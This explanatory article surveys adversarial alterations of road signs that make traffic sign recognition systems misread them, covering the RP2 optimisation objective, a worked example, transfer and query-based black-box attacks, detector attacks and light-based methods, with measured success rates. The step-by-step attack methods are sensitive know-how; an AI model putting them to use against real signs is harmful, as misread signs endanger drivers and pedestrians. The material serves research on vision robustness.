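# Altered road signs that machines misread: changes within a sign category and across categories

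## What is a road sign to a recognition system, and what counts as a category?

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a driving system that finds road signs in camera images and identifies what they mean. Most drivers know it from the small speed-limit symbol on the dashboard. Road signs are unguarded, and since 2017 researchers have regularly published experiments in which stickers, paint or printed patterns on a sign cause a TSR system to misread it.

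*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), includes a picture of a stop sign with stickers on it that a model trained on American signs read as a 45 mph speed limit. This is a cross-category alteration because the system reported a different kind of instruction, a speed limit instead of an order to stop. In a separate test, a car's camera read an altered 35 mph limit as 85. This is a same-category alteration because the system still reported a speed limit and only got the number wrong. The distinction becomes less clear once one asks who defined the categories and whether anything inside the machine corresponds to them.

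### From camera frame to speed change

A TSR system is a chain of steps, and a misreading has to survive all of them before it changes how a car drives.

Recognition starts with a video frame. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) recorded German roads with a camera that took 25 frames a second at 1360 by 1024 pixels. The signs in their frames ranged from 15 by 15 pixels to 222 by 193. At the smallest sizes, a 3 and an 8 differ by a few pixels.

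The system then searches the frame for patches that might hold a sign, a step called detection. *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, by Magnussen, Le and colleagues, describes a simple version in which a small window slides across the frame and the system flags each spot that matches a known pattern. Neural networks now do most detection, and they trade speed against accuracy. The detector YOLO is faster but less accurate than Faster R-CNN.

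The system then cuts out each candidate patch, scales it to a fixed size and passes it to a classifier, which gives a probability to each sign class on a fixed list. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) write the probability that image $x$ has label $i$ as $F_i(x)$, with $\sum_i F_i(x) = 1$. The system takes the label with the highest probability as its reading.

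The probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability a sticker takes from "stop" goes to other labels on the list. The system can therefore only misread the sign as something else on that list. Several early attacks targeted general-purpose detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose object list includes the stop sign but no other road sign. Such a detector cannot misread a stop sign as a speed limit. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, one team got these detectors to output labels such as "vase", and another aimed for "person" or "sports ball".

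The list is also flat, so it doesn't record that a 30 sign is closer to an 80 sign than to a stop sign. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) point out in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that the standard training method ignores any such structure between classes.

A car's camera normally captures a sign in many frames. Stallkamp and colleagues recorded roughly 5 to 250 images of each sign they passed, or a fifth of a second to ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second. Tracking software predicts where the sign will appear in the next frame and compares the images, so an edge hidden in one frame can be visible in another. This step may also remove a misreading that lasts only one frame.

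How a car uses the reading depends on whether a person is driving. A driver-assistance system uses it to show a symbol on the dashboard, warn a driver who is over the limit, or set a new target speed for the cruise control. The driver can look at the road and overrule the reading. In a driverless car, the reading goes to the software that plans the car's speed and stops, and there is nobody to overrule it.

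Pavlitska and colleagues think sign reading is especially vulnerable because only a camera can do it, so a laser scanner (lidar) cannot make up for the camera's error. This is true of a sign's printed face but less so of its outline. In an example from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a classifier using the camera image mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but the lidar points from the same sign still traced an octagon.

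### Shape, colour and symbol

An outline can be that informative because sign designers use it to convey part of the message. Roughly, a sign's shape and colour show the kind of instruction, and the symbol or number inside gives the specific instruction.

The *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), the United Nations treaty agreed in Vienna, sets out the principle that each class of sign has characteristic shapes and colours, with symbols preferred to words. The treaty has three classes, for danger warnings, regulations and information. It divides the regulatory class into priority signs (which include stop and give way), prohibitory or restrictive signs, mandatory signs and special regulation signs. On a typical European road, a warning sign is a red-edged triangle, a prohibition is a red-rimmed circle, a mandatory instruction such as "keep right" is a blue circle, and only the stop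 sign is an octagon.

Signs in other countries under the same treaty have looked different because the treaty long allowed a choice of designs. A post on the OpenStreetMap forum, *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, gives two examples. Cuba and Pakistan have had a stop sign made of a triangle inside a circle, and mandatory signs across Latin America have the red rim of a prohibition. Amendments that remove both options were due to take effect on 12 November 2026 everywhere except Chile and the Netherlands, which rejected them. The United Nations' *Acceptation d’amendements à la Convention* (2026) gives 12 May 2026 as the date of their acceptance. Where mandatory signs have red rims, shape and colour do not distinguish an order from a ban, so a recognition system can tell them apart only by the symbol.

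In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), or Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, sorts signs by function into regulatory, warning and guide signs. It also reserves some shapes for a single sign. Only a stop sign may be an octagon, and only a yield sign may be a triangle pointing down. The manual advises road agencies against mounting another sign on the back of a stop sign if it would stick out and alter the octagonal outline.

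Most American warning signs are diamonds, and regulatory signs are rectangles unless the manual specifies otherwise. Shape can therefore help a system tell a warning sign from a regulatory one, but it doesn't help distinguish between rectangular signs. For example, the Federal Highway Administration sets the same minimum size, 24 by 30 inches, for speed limit and "Do Not Pass" signs on single-lane conventional roads. American speed limit signs are white rectangles, while European ones are red-rimmed circles, so a result for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

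### GTSRB and LISA

Research on altered signs leans heavily on two collections of images, one German and one American.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) began as a competition, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) describe in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. They recorded about ten hours of video while driving around Germany in daylight. From this they labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, dropped the signs and classes with too few images, and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. The result was 51,840 images in 43 classes. Each image is a close crop around one sign, so GTSRB tests classification but not detection.

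To analyse the results, the organisers sorted the 43 classes into six groups of similar signs:

- speed limits
- other prohibitory signs, such as overtaking bans
- derestriction signs, which end a limit or a ban
- mandatory signs, in blue
- danger signs, in triangles
- unique signs, such as stop and yield, each with a design of its own

LISA, the American counterpart, has about 6,000 annotated images in 47 classes. LISA-CNN, the model that misread the altered stop sign as a 45 mph limit, is a small network with three convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and a final layer that picks the class. Pavlitska and colleagues note that LISA-CNN and its German counterpart, GTSRB-CNN, became the standard targets for later attack studies. Much of what researchers know about altered signs therefore concerns these two modest classifiers.

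Other datasets divide signs into classes differently. According to the survey, a Swedish dataset has 20 classes, a Chinese one 221 and a worldwide one 313. With more classes, a classifier has more possible wrong answers, and any given sign often has more similar-looking signs in other classes.

### Where the boundary runs

Whether a misreading crosses categories depends on the classification system. For four misreadings, the table shows whether the true sign and the reported sign belong to the same category under the US manual, the Vienna Convention and the GTSRB groups, and whether they have the same outline.

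| Misreading | US manual | Vienna Convention | GTSRB groups | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 limit read as 85 | together (regulatory) | together (prohibitory) | together | same |
| Speed limit read as overtaking ban | together (regulatory) | together (prohibitory) | apart | same |
| Speed limit read as "keep right" | together (regulatory) | apart (prohibitory, mandatory) | apart | same |
| Stop read as speed limit | together (regulatory) | apart (priority, prohibitory) | apart | different |

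The American manual puts stop signs and speed limits in the same chapter, so the stop sign result is a change within a category. The Vienna subdivisions separate those two signs but group speed limits with overtaking bans. A misreading such as a speed limit taken for a warning would be a change across categories under every classification.

Researchers have also proposed other ways to define categories. Chandrasekaran and colleagues group signs by shape alone, which would put European speed limit and "keep right" signs in the same category. Mori and colleagues merge kinds of object that require the same behaviour from a vehicle under German traffic law. They do not subdivide traffic signs, but applying their rule strictly to signs would produce very small categories, because speed limits of 30 and 80 require different driving.

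From here on, a category is a group of signs that share a function and usually a shape and colour scheme. The categories are speed limits, other prohibitions, mandatory signs, warnings, and signs of unique design such as stop and yield. A same-category alteration makes the system misread a sign as another in its category, such as a 30 limit as an 80 limit. A cross-category alteration makes the system misread a sign as one from a different category, such as a stop sign as a speed limit.

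This definition closely follows the GTSRB groups, mainly because so many of the measurements use that dataset. GTSRB's derestriction signs form a small extra category in the few cases where they matter. A stop sign read as a yield sign is an awkward case. Under the definition, it counts as a same-category change, and both signs govern priority and use red and white. But the signs have different outlines and arrange the colours differently, so the change has little in common with confusing 30 and 80 speed limit signs.

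### What people and early classifiers confused

This sorting matters mainly because a machine with a flat list of classes doesn't make its mistakes at random. Eight of GTSRB's 43 classes are speed limits, so a random error on a speed limit would land on another speed limit one time in six. The benchmark's results on unaltered signs differ greatly from that rate.

In a 2012 paper, Stallkamp and colleagues compared machines with people on 12,630 test images. Thirty-two volunteers classified about 400 images each. The researchers also tested eight people on a smaller set and had the best of them classify all the test images. The best machine was a committee of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which combines the outputs of several networks. Random forests, which take a majority vote of 500 decision trees, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a statistical method that needs little computation,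 represent the simpler techniques of the time. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Group | Best person | Committee of CNNs | Random forests | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 98.32 | 99.47 | 95.95 | 95.37 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.87 | 99.93 | 99.13 | 96.80 |
| Derestriction | 98.89 | 99.72 | 87.50 | 85.83 |
| Mandatory | 100.00 | 99.89 | 99.27 | 97.18 |
| Danger | 99.21 | 99.07 | 92.08 | 93.73 |
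| Unique | 100.00 | 99.22 | 98.73 | 98.63 |
| All signs | 99.22 | 99.46 | 96.14 | 95.68 |

For people and all but one of the machines, errors were concentrated among speed limit signs and danger signs. In these groups, people and machines mostly mistook a sign for another from the same group, getting the general shape right but the number or picture wrong. Speed limits accounted for more than 70% of the best person's errors, usually because of low resolution. Among the danger signs, a typical error was confusing the exclamation mark with the traffic light. Another was confusing the winding road with the leaping deer, because the black pixels run diagonally on both signs.

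A simpler method shows the same pattern more strongly. In the first round of the competition, Stallkamp and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour program, which labels a sign by finding the three most similar training images. It correctly labelled 61% of speed limits and 54% of danger signs, but 99% of unique signs such as the stop sign, which a program can recognise almost without reading the word on it.

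Some confusions did cross between groups, and most of those the organisers explain have a simple cause. In the first round, programs often took blue mandatory signs for speed limits. Most of the programs used only a description of the image's edges, and without colour a blue disc and a red-rimmed disc are both just circles. The one leading team that used colour almost eliminated this mistake. When a program or a person misread one of the other prohibitory signs, they usually took it for another sign in that group or for a speed limit, which has the same red rim.

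LDA even tended to classify any round sign as a speed limit. The organisers attribute this to the training data, a third of which consists of speed limits. More than 15% of the errors made by the committee of CNNs came from one physical sign, a yellow diamond marking right of way, in frames so overexposed that the yellow had mostly washed out.

In most of these cases, the wrong answer had the same outline as the true sign, even when its function was different. Outline therefore seems to have limited accidental errors more than category did, with a round speed limit sign easier to confuse with a round "keep right" sign than with an octagonal stop sign. This evidence covers errors caused by blur, distance and bad light, but an attacker who computes a pattern against a particular model is not restricted to the mistakes the model makes by accident.

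On clean images, the best recognition programs do slightly better than the average person. The best score on the leaderboard that the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum keeps for GTSRB is 99.71%, against 98.84% for the average person. Real signs are often not clean, though. The mandatory signs that the 2011 programs had most trouble with included "pass on left" and "pass on right". These signs usually stand low enough to reach easily, and Stallkamp and colleagues often found them covered in stickers or spray paint. Magnussen and colleagues cite a survey of 97,314 signs in Utah in which almost 7% had damage, and people had caused at least 22% of that damage on purpose. By their estimate, that means about one Utah sign in 65 has been vandalized.

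## How does a sticker give a sign a new meaning for a machine?

Random damage doesn't necessarily change what a machine reads. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes laboratory tests in which the researchers' classifier still read a speed limit sign correctly after they covered part of it or put stickers on it at random.

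Marks that change how a machine reads a sign work in one of two ways. A legible alteration edits the sign's own symbols, so a person might read the new instruction too. An adversarial pattern is computed to make a model misread the sign, but it leaves the symbols readable, and people disregard it.

### Editing the sign and fooling the model

The McAfee team first computed adversarial stickers that made their own classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45. They then showed a stickered sign to the Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla, which read it as 85. They removed stickers to find out when the misreading would stop, but it continued even when the only alteration was a small mark on the first digit that made the 3 look more like an 8.

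Mobileye disputed that this was an attack. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, a company spokesperson suggested that even a person would read the sign as 85. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reports a milder version of the claim, that drivers "can also be fooled". McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. These accounts are compatible, because a person could miss the tampering whether they read 85 or 35. Neither company cites a test of which number drivers read.

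Whether the camera made an error depends on what counts as the right answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that this is hard to define once someone has altered an image. They use the label people gave the clean image, assuming the change is too small to alter the true class. A legible alteration breaks that assumption. If the 3 in 35 now looks like an 8, a camera that outputs 85 has read the sign correctly. The legal limit is still 35, so the car has the wrong speed limit, but much of the fault lies in the sign, and a better classifier may not help.

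Training a model to ignore small changes could even cause errors. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies small changes that alter the label people would give an image but not the model's label, the reverse of the usual attack. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a model that has learned to ignore small changes still outputs 3. Another model had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change below a set size would alter its correct answer. On digits that the researchers edited by hand within that size, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time.

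A camera should ignore the edit on McAfee's altered sign. But similar strokes distinguish a real 35 from a real 85, so a camera that learned to ignore them could confuse real signs.

People mostly still read the original symbol despite adversarial patterns. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, a 2015 paper, describes tests in which 349 people looked at original and altered handwritten digits. They recognised the vast majority of the altered digits, and with moderate changes in intensity they did about as well as on the originals.

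The two routes are not sharply distinct, though. Elsayed and colleagues added faint patterns, computed to fool ten models at once, to pictures that they showed 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds. The patterns influenced people's answers, such as "cat" or "dog", even though the researchers had kept them weak enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the right animal. Drivers also only glance at signs, but the experiment did not use road signs.

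### Why small marks can be enough

Sign classifiers commonly take images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, or one point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, much as borders divide a map into countries. The classifier's scores for "stop" and "speed limit 45" are equal on the border between those two regions. A sticker changes some of the numbers and so moves the point, and if the point crosses a border, the classifier gives the sign a different label.

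A small change to the image of a stop sign can make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign, provided the change moves the image towards the network's boundary between the two categories. For a person to make the same mistake, the sign's outline, colour and symbol would all have to change.

One long-standing explanation is that many small effects add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that "stop" leads "45" by 10 points, and that each of the image's 3,072 numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts that lead up or down with a weight of 0.1. An attacker who knows the direction of every weight can change each number by just 0.04 and lower the lead by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.04, or about 12 points, which is enough to flip the answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the lead by about 0.2 points. A sticker makes fewer but larger changes, and their effects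 add up in the same way. For example, 200 numbers that each change by 0.6 also shift the lead by 12 points.

Real networks are more complicated, but measurements show that their borders are also close by. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest border around each of 100 small photographs of things such as dogs and horses, then searched again at right angles to every direction they had already found. The distance grew only slowly as they added directions. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to cross a border became visible to people only after about the fiftieth direction. An attacker therefore has many different small changes to choose from, which matters when printing and weather rule most of them out.

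In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) collected images that a network confidently assigned to one class, and found that these varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Natural photographs of such a class vary in only about 20. The region that the network assigns to the class therefore extends in almost every direction and fills nearly all of the space, so any image is close to it, including an image of something else.

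Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong answer, needs only slightly larger changes than an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer. The gap shrinks as images get bigger. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space or the design of neural networks. All three groups let the change fall anywhere in the image, which isn't possible for someone altering a real sign.

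### What a mark on a real sign has to survive

The best-known method for real signs is Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues presented in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They list the obstacles that make a road sign harder to attack than a digital image.

The car's camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, in changing light and weather, perhaps through a dirty lens. The attacker controls only the sign, not the trees or buildings behind it. A printer cannot reproduce some colours and gets others slightly wrong. The camera may also fail to record a change too faint for people to see.

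Distance alone keeps a camera from capturing fine detail on a sign. A mark a tenth as wide as the sign would be about 22 pixels wide in the largest GTSRB images and one or two in the smallest, where blur would mix it with its surroundings. Marks on real signs therefore need to be larger and stronger than changes made to a digital image. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which more effective patches are usually easier to notice.

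The machine also has to keep misreading the sign as the car moves. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify only some of the video frames and take a majority vote, so a pattern that works from only one spot on the road would have little effect.

### The RP2 objective

RP2 turns these obstacles into a single quantity for a computer to minimise:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

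Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, which will become the marks on the sign. $M_x$ is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the image. Multiplying $\delta$ by the mask erases any change outside the permitted area, which keeps the marks on the sign. Eykholt and colleagues also shaped the mask to look like graffiti, because people are used to graffiti on signs and ignore it.

The first term, $\lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p$, penalises the size of the marks. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measures the total change, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the other terms, so a higher $\lambda$ gives fainter marks.

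NPS stands for non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues adapted from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. For each colour in the marks, the computer measures its distance from every colour the printer can produce and multiplies those distances together. If the colour exactly matches a printable one, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. Colours far from anything printable add a large penalty.

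Only the last term pushes towards a misreading. In it, $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, and the loss $J$ is large when the classifier's answer is far from that label. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many views $x_i$ of the sign. Some are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are artificial variations with a shifted crop, a different brightness or a distorted shape. $T_i$ applies each view's geometry to the marks, so that if the sign appears rotated, the marks rotate with it.

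Real photographs are included because artificial variations may miss physical effects. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) used a similar objective with only artificial variations. One of their altered stop signs made a classifier output "speed limit 45" with more than 99% confidence on the digital image, but when they printed the sign and moved a camera towards it, the attack success rate across the video was 0%. A sign made with the same method for another model, LISA-CNN, had a success rate of 100%. The lack of real photographs therefore can't fully explain the failure, and the choice of model clearly matters too.

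The target $y^*$ can be any label on the classifier's list. The formula doesn't include sign categories, so "yield" and "speed limit 45" are equally valid targets for a stop sign, and any difference in difficulty must come from the model and the sign. The formula also doesn't measure what people notice. The size penalty gives some support to the claim that drivers will disregard the marks, but that claim rests largely on the graffiti-like mask.

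### A worked example

In another example with invented figures, an attacker wants a classifier to read a stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign and averages the loss over two views, one near and one far. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "45", which is a common choice.

On the clean sign, the model gives "45" a probability of 0.01 both up close and from far away, so the average loss is 4.6. The computer then tries a fine speckle. Up close, the speckle raises the probability to 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. From far away, the camera blurs the speckle into a flat tint, so the probability stays at 0.01 and the loss at 4.6. The average loss falls to about 2.4.

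A few coarse blocks raise the probability only to 0.5 up close, but they remain visible through the blur, so they also raise it to 0.5 from far away. The loss is 0.7 in both views, so the average is also 0.7. The computer selects the blocks, even though the speckle was far better in the near view.

The other two terms then adjust the result. The size penalty shrinks any block that can be made smaller without much loss of probability, and the printability term shifts hard-to-print colours towards printable ones. In practice, the computer makes thousands of small adjustments over many more views. When Eykholt and colleagues put marks computed this way on a real stop sign, LISA-CNN classified it as a 45 speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car.

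### Without access to the model

RP2 is a white-box attack, which means it needs access to the model's weights. The computer uses them to calculate the gradient, or how much the model's output would change with each pixel, and then uses the gradient to decide which way to adjust each mark. Carmakers don't publish their models' weights. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy, but they left black-box use of RP2 as an open question.

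An attacker can get around this by training a substitute model and computing a pattern that fools it, in the hope that the pattern also fools the real target. This is called transfer, and it can work because models that learn the same task often share weaknesses, even when their designs differ. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work in which patterns that fooled five models at once were more likely to fool a sixth.

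For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers trained two substitute classifiers on GTSRB's speed limit signs. They checked whether their adversarial patterns also worked on a third classifier with a different design, then tested them on a real car. They used only speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised nothing else. Whether an attacker makes a sign look like another in its category or one from a different category can therefore depend on which signs the target system recognises.

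A patch computed to fool one model does not reliably fool others, and when it does, the reason can be unclear. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of RP2 patches on a real 35 mph sign photographed from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers, none of which had been used to compute the patches, misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases. The patches covered about 19% of the sign, so some of those errors may have occurred simply because the patches hid part of it.

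The other way is to query the target repeatedly. *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues) distinguishes two situations. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each label. They can change a pattern slightly, check whether confidence in the true label rises or falls, and so estimate the gradient without looking inside the model. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label, so they can't tell whether a change that left the label the same came close to altering it.

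Hsiao and colleagues simulated patches of light on daytime GTSRB images. Their score-based method made GTSRB-CNN misread 50.4% of the images when it used 40 queries and 75.2% when it used 400. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted.

A car's dashboard normally shows a single sign and no probabilities, so it supports a decision-based attack at best. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues assume in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that an attacker can read the model's probabilities, for instance through a debugging interface. McAfee's researchers instead watched the display while they removed stickers, which amounts to a slow, manual decision-based attack.

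### Attacking a detector

So far, the model has received a neat crop of the sign, which Eykholt and colleagues made by hand. When they cropped roughly at random instead, the share of images that LISA-CNN classified as the target fell from 100% to an average of 70%.

A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and the boxes it draws are rarely exact. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) gives this as a reason why detectors should be harder to attack than classifiers. In its test, stop signs that had fooled a classifier did not fool either of two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

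Within a year of that paper, *ShapeShifter* (2018) presented a targeted attack on Faster R-CNN. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains how the attack works. Faster R-CNN first proposes many regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one and refines its box. The attack runs the image through the detector once, keeps the regions that the detector does not discard, and computes a pattern that pushes the classification of all of them towards the target class. Changing the classification of only one region would not be enough, because an overlapping region could still be classified as a stop sign. Like RP2, the method averages over many simulated views.

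Attacks on detectors can have two other results. In a hiding attack, the detector misses the sign. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes altered stop signs that YOLO failed to recognise in more than 85% of the frames of a laboratory video. In an appearing attack, the system reports a sign that isn't there. The same paper gives early results of stickers causing this error, and *Rogue Signs* (2018) includes a logo that a recognition system classified as a "no passing" sign with a confidence of 1.0.

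When a system uses a detector to find signs and a separate classifier to identify them, an attack that hides a sign only has to fool the detector. Changing a sign's meaning is more delicate, because the detector must still find the altered sign and the classifier must then misread it.

### Methods that leave no mark

Light can also make a classifier mistake one sign for another, without leaving anything on the sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a test by Hsiao and colleagues in which reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80. Other researchers have used shadows, torchlight, projectors and lasers. Infrared light is harder to notice, because people can't see it but many camera sensors record it. Zimmer and colleagues used it for targeted attacks, including on a moving vehicle. In *The Spectrum Strikes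 Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a rotating infrared display in front of the sign. With typical cameras, the display works only at dawn or at night. Both infrared methods need a camera without an infrared filter.

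## How reliably can a sign be made to read as one from another category?

Most of the physical evidence for cross-category alterations comes from one case, a stop sign that a classifier reads as a speed limit. In the best-known trials, the alteration worked in two thirds to all of the photographs. But those trials used two small classifiers, and similar attacks on other models have sometimes failed completely.

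### Stop signs read as speed limits

Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves. LISA-CNN covered 17 common American signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN covered the 43 German classes and classified 95.7% correctly. The team had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with American ones. GTSRB-CNN correctly classified 99.4% of the 181 photographs the team took of American stop signs.

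In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. They tried the steepest angles only at 5 feet, and from 25 feet onwards the camera faced the sign directly. The attack was white-box, meaning they designed it with access to the classifier's internals, and it aimed for a specific wrong label. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave that label and had also read a clean sign correctly from the same position.

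One alteration was a full-size poster of a stop sign with faint changes that made it look faded. The other two were sets of stickers on a real stop sign, one resembling graffiti and the other abstract art. For the driving test, the team mounted a phone in a car and drove at up to 20 mph towards a sign that a colleague held up in a mostly empty car park. They cropped the sign from every tenth frame. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the number of frames used to calculate each percentage.

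| Alteration of the stop sign | Classifier | Target | Photographs read as target | Video frames read as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | no driving test |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 |

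The graffiti figure of 10 out of 15 is the same in the 2017 version and the final one. All five failures were at 10 feet or less, where LISA-CNN classified four photographs as "stop" and one as "yield". The failures in the driving tests came within about 5 feet of the sign, a distance that a car at 20 mph covers in less than a fifth of a second. A majority vote over the frames would have classified the sign as a speed limit sign in all three driving tests.

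LISA-CNN read a clean stop sign with an average confidence of 96.8%. Its average confidence in "speed limit 45" was lower, at 80.5% for the poster, 62.4% for the abstract stickers and 47.9% for the graffiti. A system that discarded readings with confidence below, say, 50% would have rejected some of the successful attacks.

GTSRB-CNN was usually more confident, and its second choices suggest that the stickers had moved the sign well into the speed limit category. In nine of the 12 photographs that it read as an 80 limit, its second choice was another speed limit, usually 100. LISA-CNN's second choice with the abstract stickers was still "stop" in 13 of the 15 photographs.

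These rates are close to a best case for the attacker. The team knew the classifiers' weights and adjusted the printed stickers by hand to make them work better. Neighbouring video frames also look alike, so 28 successes in 33 frames are weaker evidence than 28 successes in 33 separate trials.

Random crops lowered the attack's success rate on LISA-CNN to 70%, but still led to a wrong label 90% of the time. GTSRB-CNN gave the target label for only 60% of its random crops, but all of its labels were wrong. So a poor crop often changed which wrong sign the classifier reported, but seldom restored the correct label.

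### A warning sign that moved both ways

Eykholt and colleagues also altered a right-turn warning sign, again with a faded-looking poster, aiming to have it read as a stop sign. The two signs look very different, since the warning sign is a diamond and a stop sign is an octagon, and the team deliberately kept the changes faint.

LISA-CNN classified 11 of the 15 photographs as "stop", three as "added lane", one as "yield" and none as "right turn". Added lane is another warning sign, so those three errors stayed within the category, while the other 12 crossed into signs of unique design. The text of the 2017 version gives the added-lane share as 33.7%, but its table lists three of the 15 photographs, or 20%.

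The team suggest that warning signs look so similar that a small change is enough to confuse them. In six of the 11 photographs that LISA-CNN read as "stop", its second choice was "added lane", another warning sign, which fits this explanation. It seems that the alteration easily kept LISA-CNN from reading the sign correctly, and usually, but not always, made it choose "stop" over another warning sign.

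I wouldn't lean on this result very hard, as it comes from one sign and the readings were weak.

LISA-CNN's confidence in "stop" averaged about 32% over those 11 photographs, with a low of 13%. The classifier was also trained on only 70 images of the right-turn sign, the fewest for any of its 17 classes, which may have made its reading of that sign unusually easy to change.

### The objection from detectors

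None of these tests included a detector. Lu and colleagues found in 2017 that altered stop signs did not fool the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Evtimov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lu's group that used small printouts with changes too faint for people to see. A camera was unlikely to capture those changes, so that experiment was a weaker test of detectors than the later one.

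The objection did not hold for long. Three members of the same group published attacks on detectors in December 2017, and *ShapeShifter* followed in 2018. According to *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), both attacks needed large changes to the sign.

Fooling a detector trained on COCO doesn't show that a sign can be made to read as one from another category, because the stop sign is the only road sign such a detector can identify. Testing this requires a system that both finds signs and distinguishes many kinds of them.

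### Altered signs, logos and blank discs

Sitawarin and colleagues built such a system. A simple detector searched each frame for circles, and a GTSRB-trained classifier with 98.5% accuracy identified what was inside them. All of their attacks were targeted, and each started from a real sign, a familiar logo or a blank coloured disc.

The classifier can read logos and blank discs as road signs because it has no "not a sign" label. It labels an ordinary logo with low confidence, and the label changes with the viewing angle. A computed pattern makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen label with high confidence from many angles.

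The team first tested the alterations on digital images. They took 22 pictures of signs and computed 20 alterations of each, with targets chosen at random. The classifier gave the target label for 54% of the 440 altered images, and for 37% after simulated changes in angle, brightness and size. For logos the figures were 86% and 65%.

The results for altered signs are not split by category, but the researchers chose the targets at random. The largest GTSRB category, danger signs, has 15 of the 43 classes, so at least two thirds of the possible targets for any starting sign were in another category. The 54% is therefore mainly a cross-category result, and it covers far more pairs of signs than the stop sign trials do.

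For the road test, the team chose two examples of each kind that had done well in simulation and printed them 30 inches across. They drove towards each one at about 16 km/h, starting 25 metres away, and the system processed every fifth frame. The success rate is the share of frames in which the system reported the target, counting only frames in which it detected a sign.

The rates were 92.8% for altered signs, 96.5% for blank discs and 52.5% for logos. None of these is evidence that a sign can change category on the road. For the altered signs, both the true sign and the target were speed limits, and Sitawarin and colleagues say that this pairing may have contributed to the high rate. Logos and blank discs had no sign category to begin with, so their rates don't measure a change of category.

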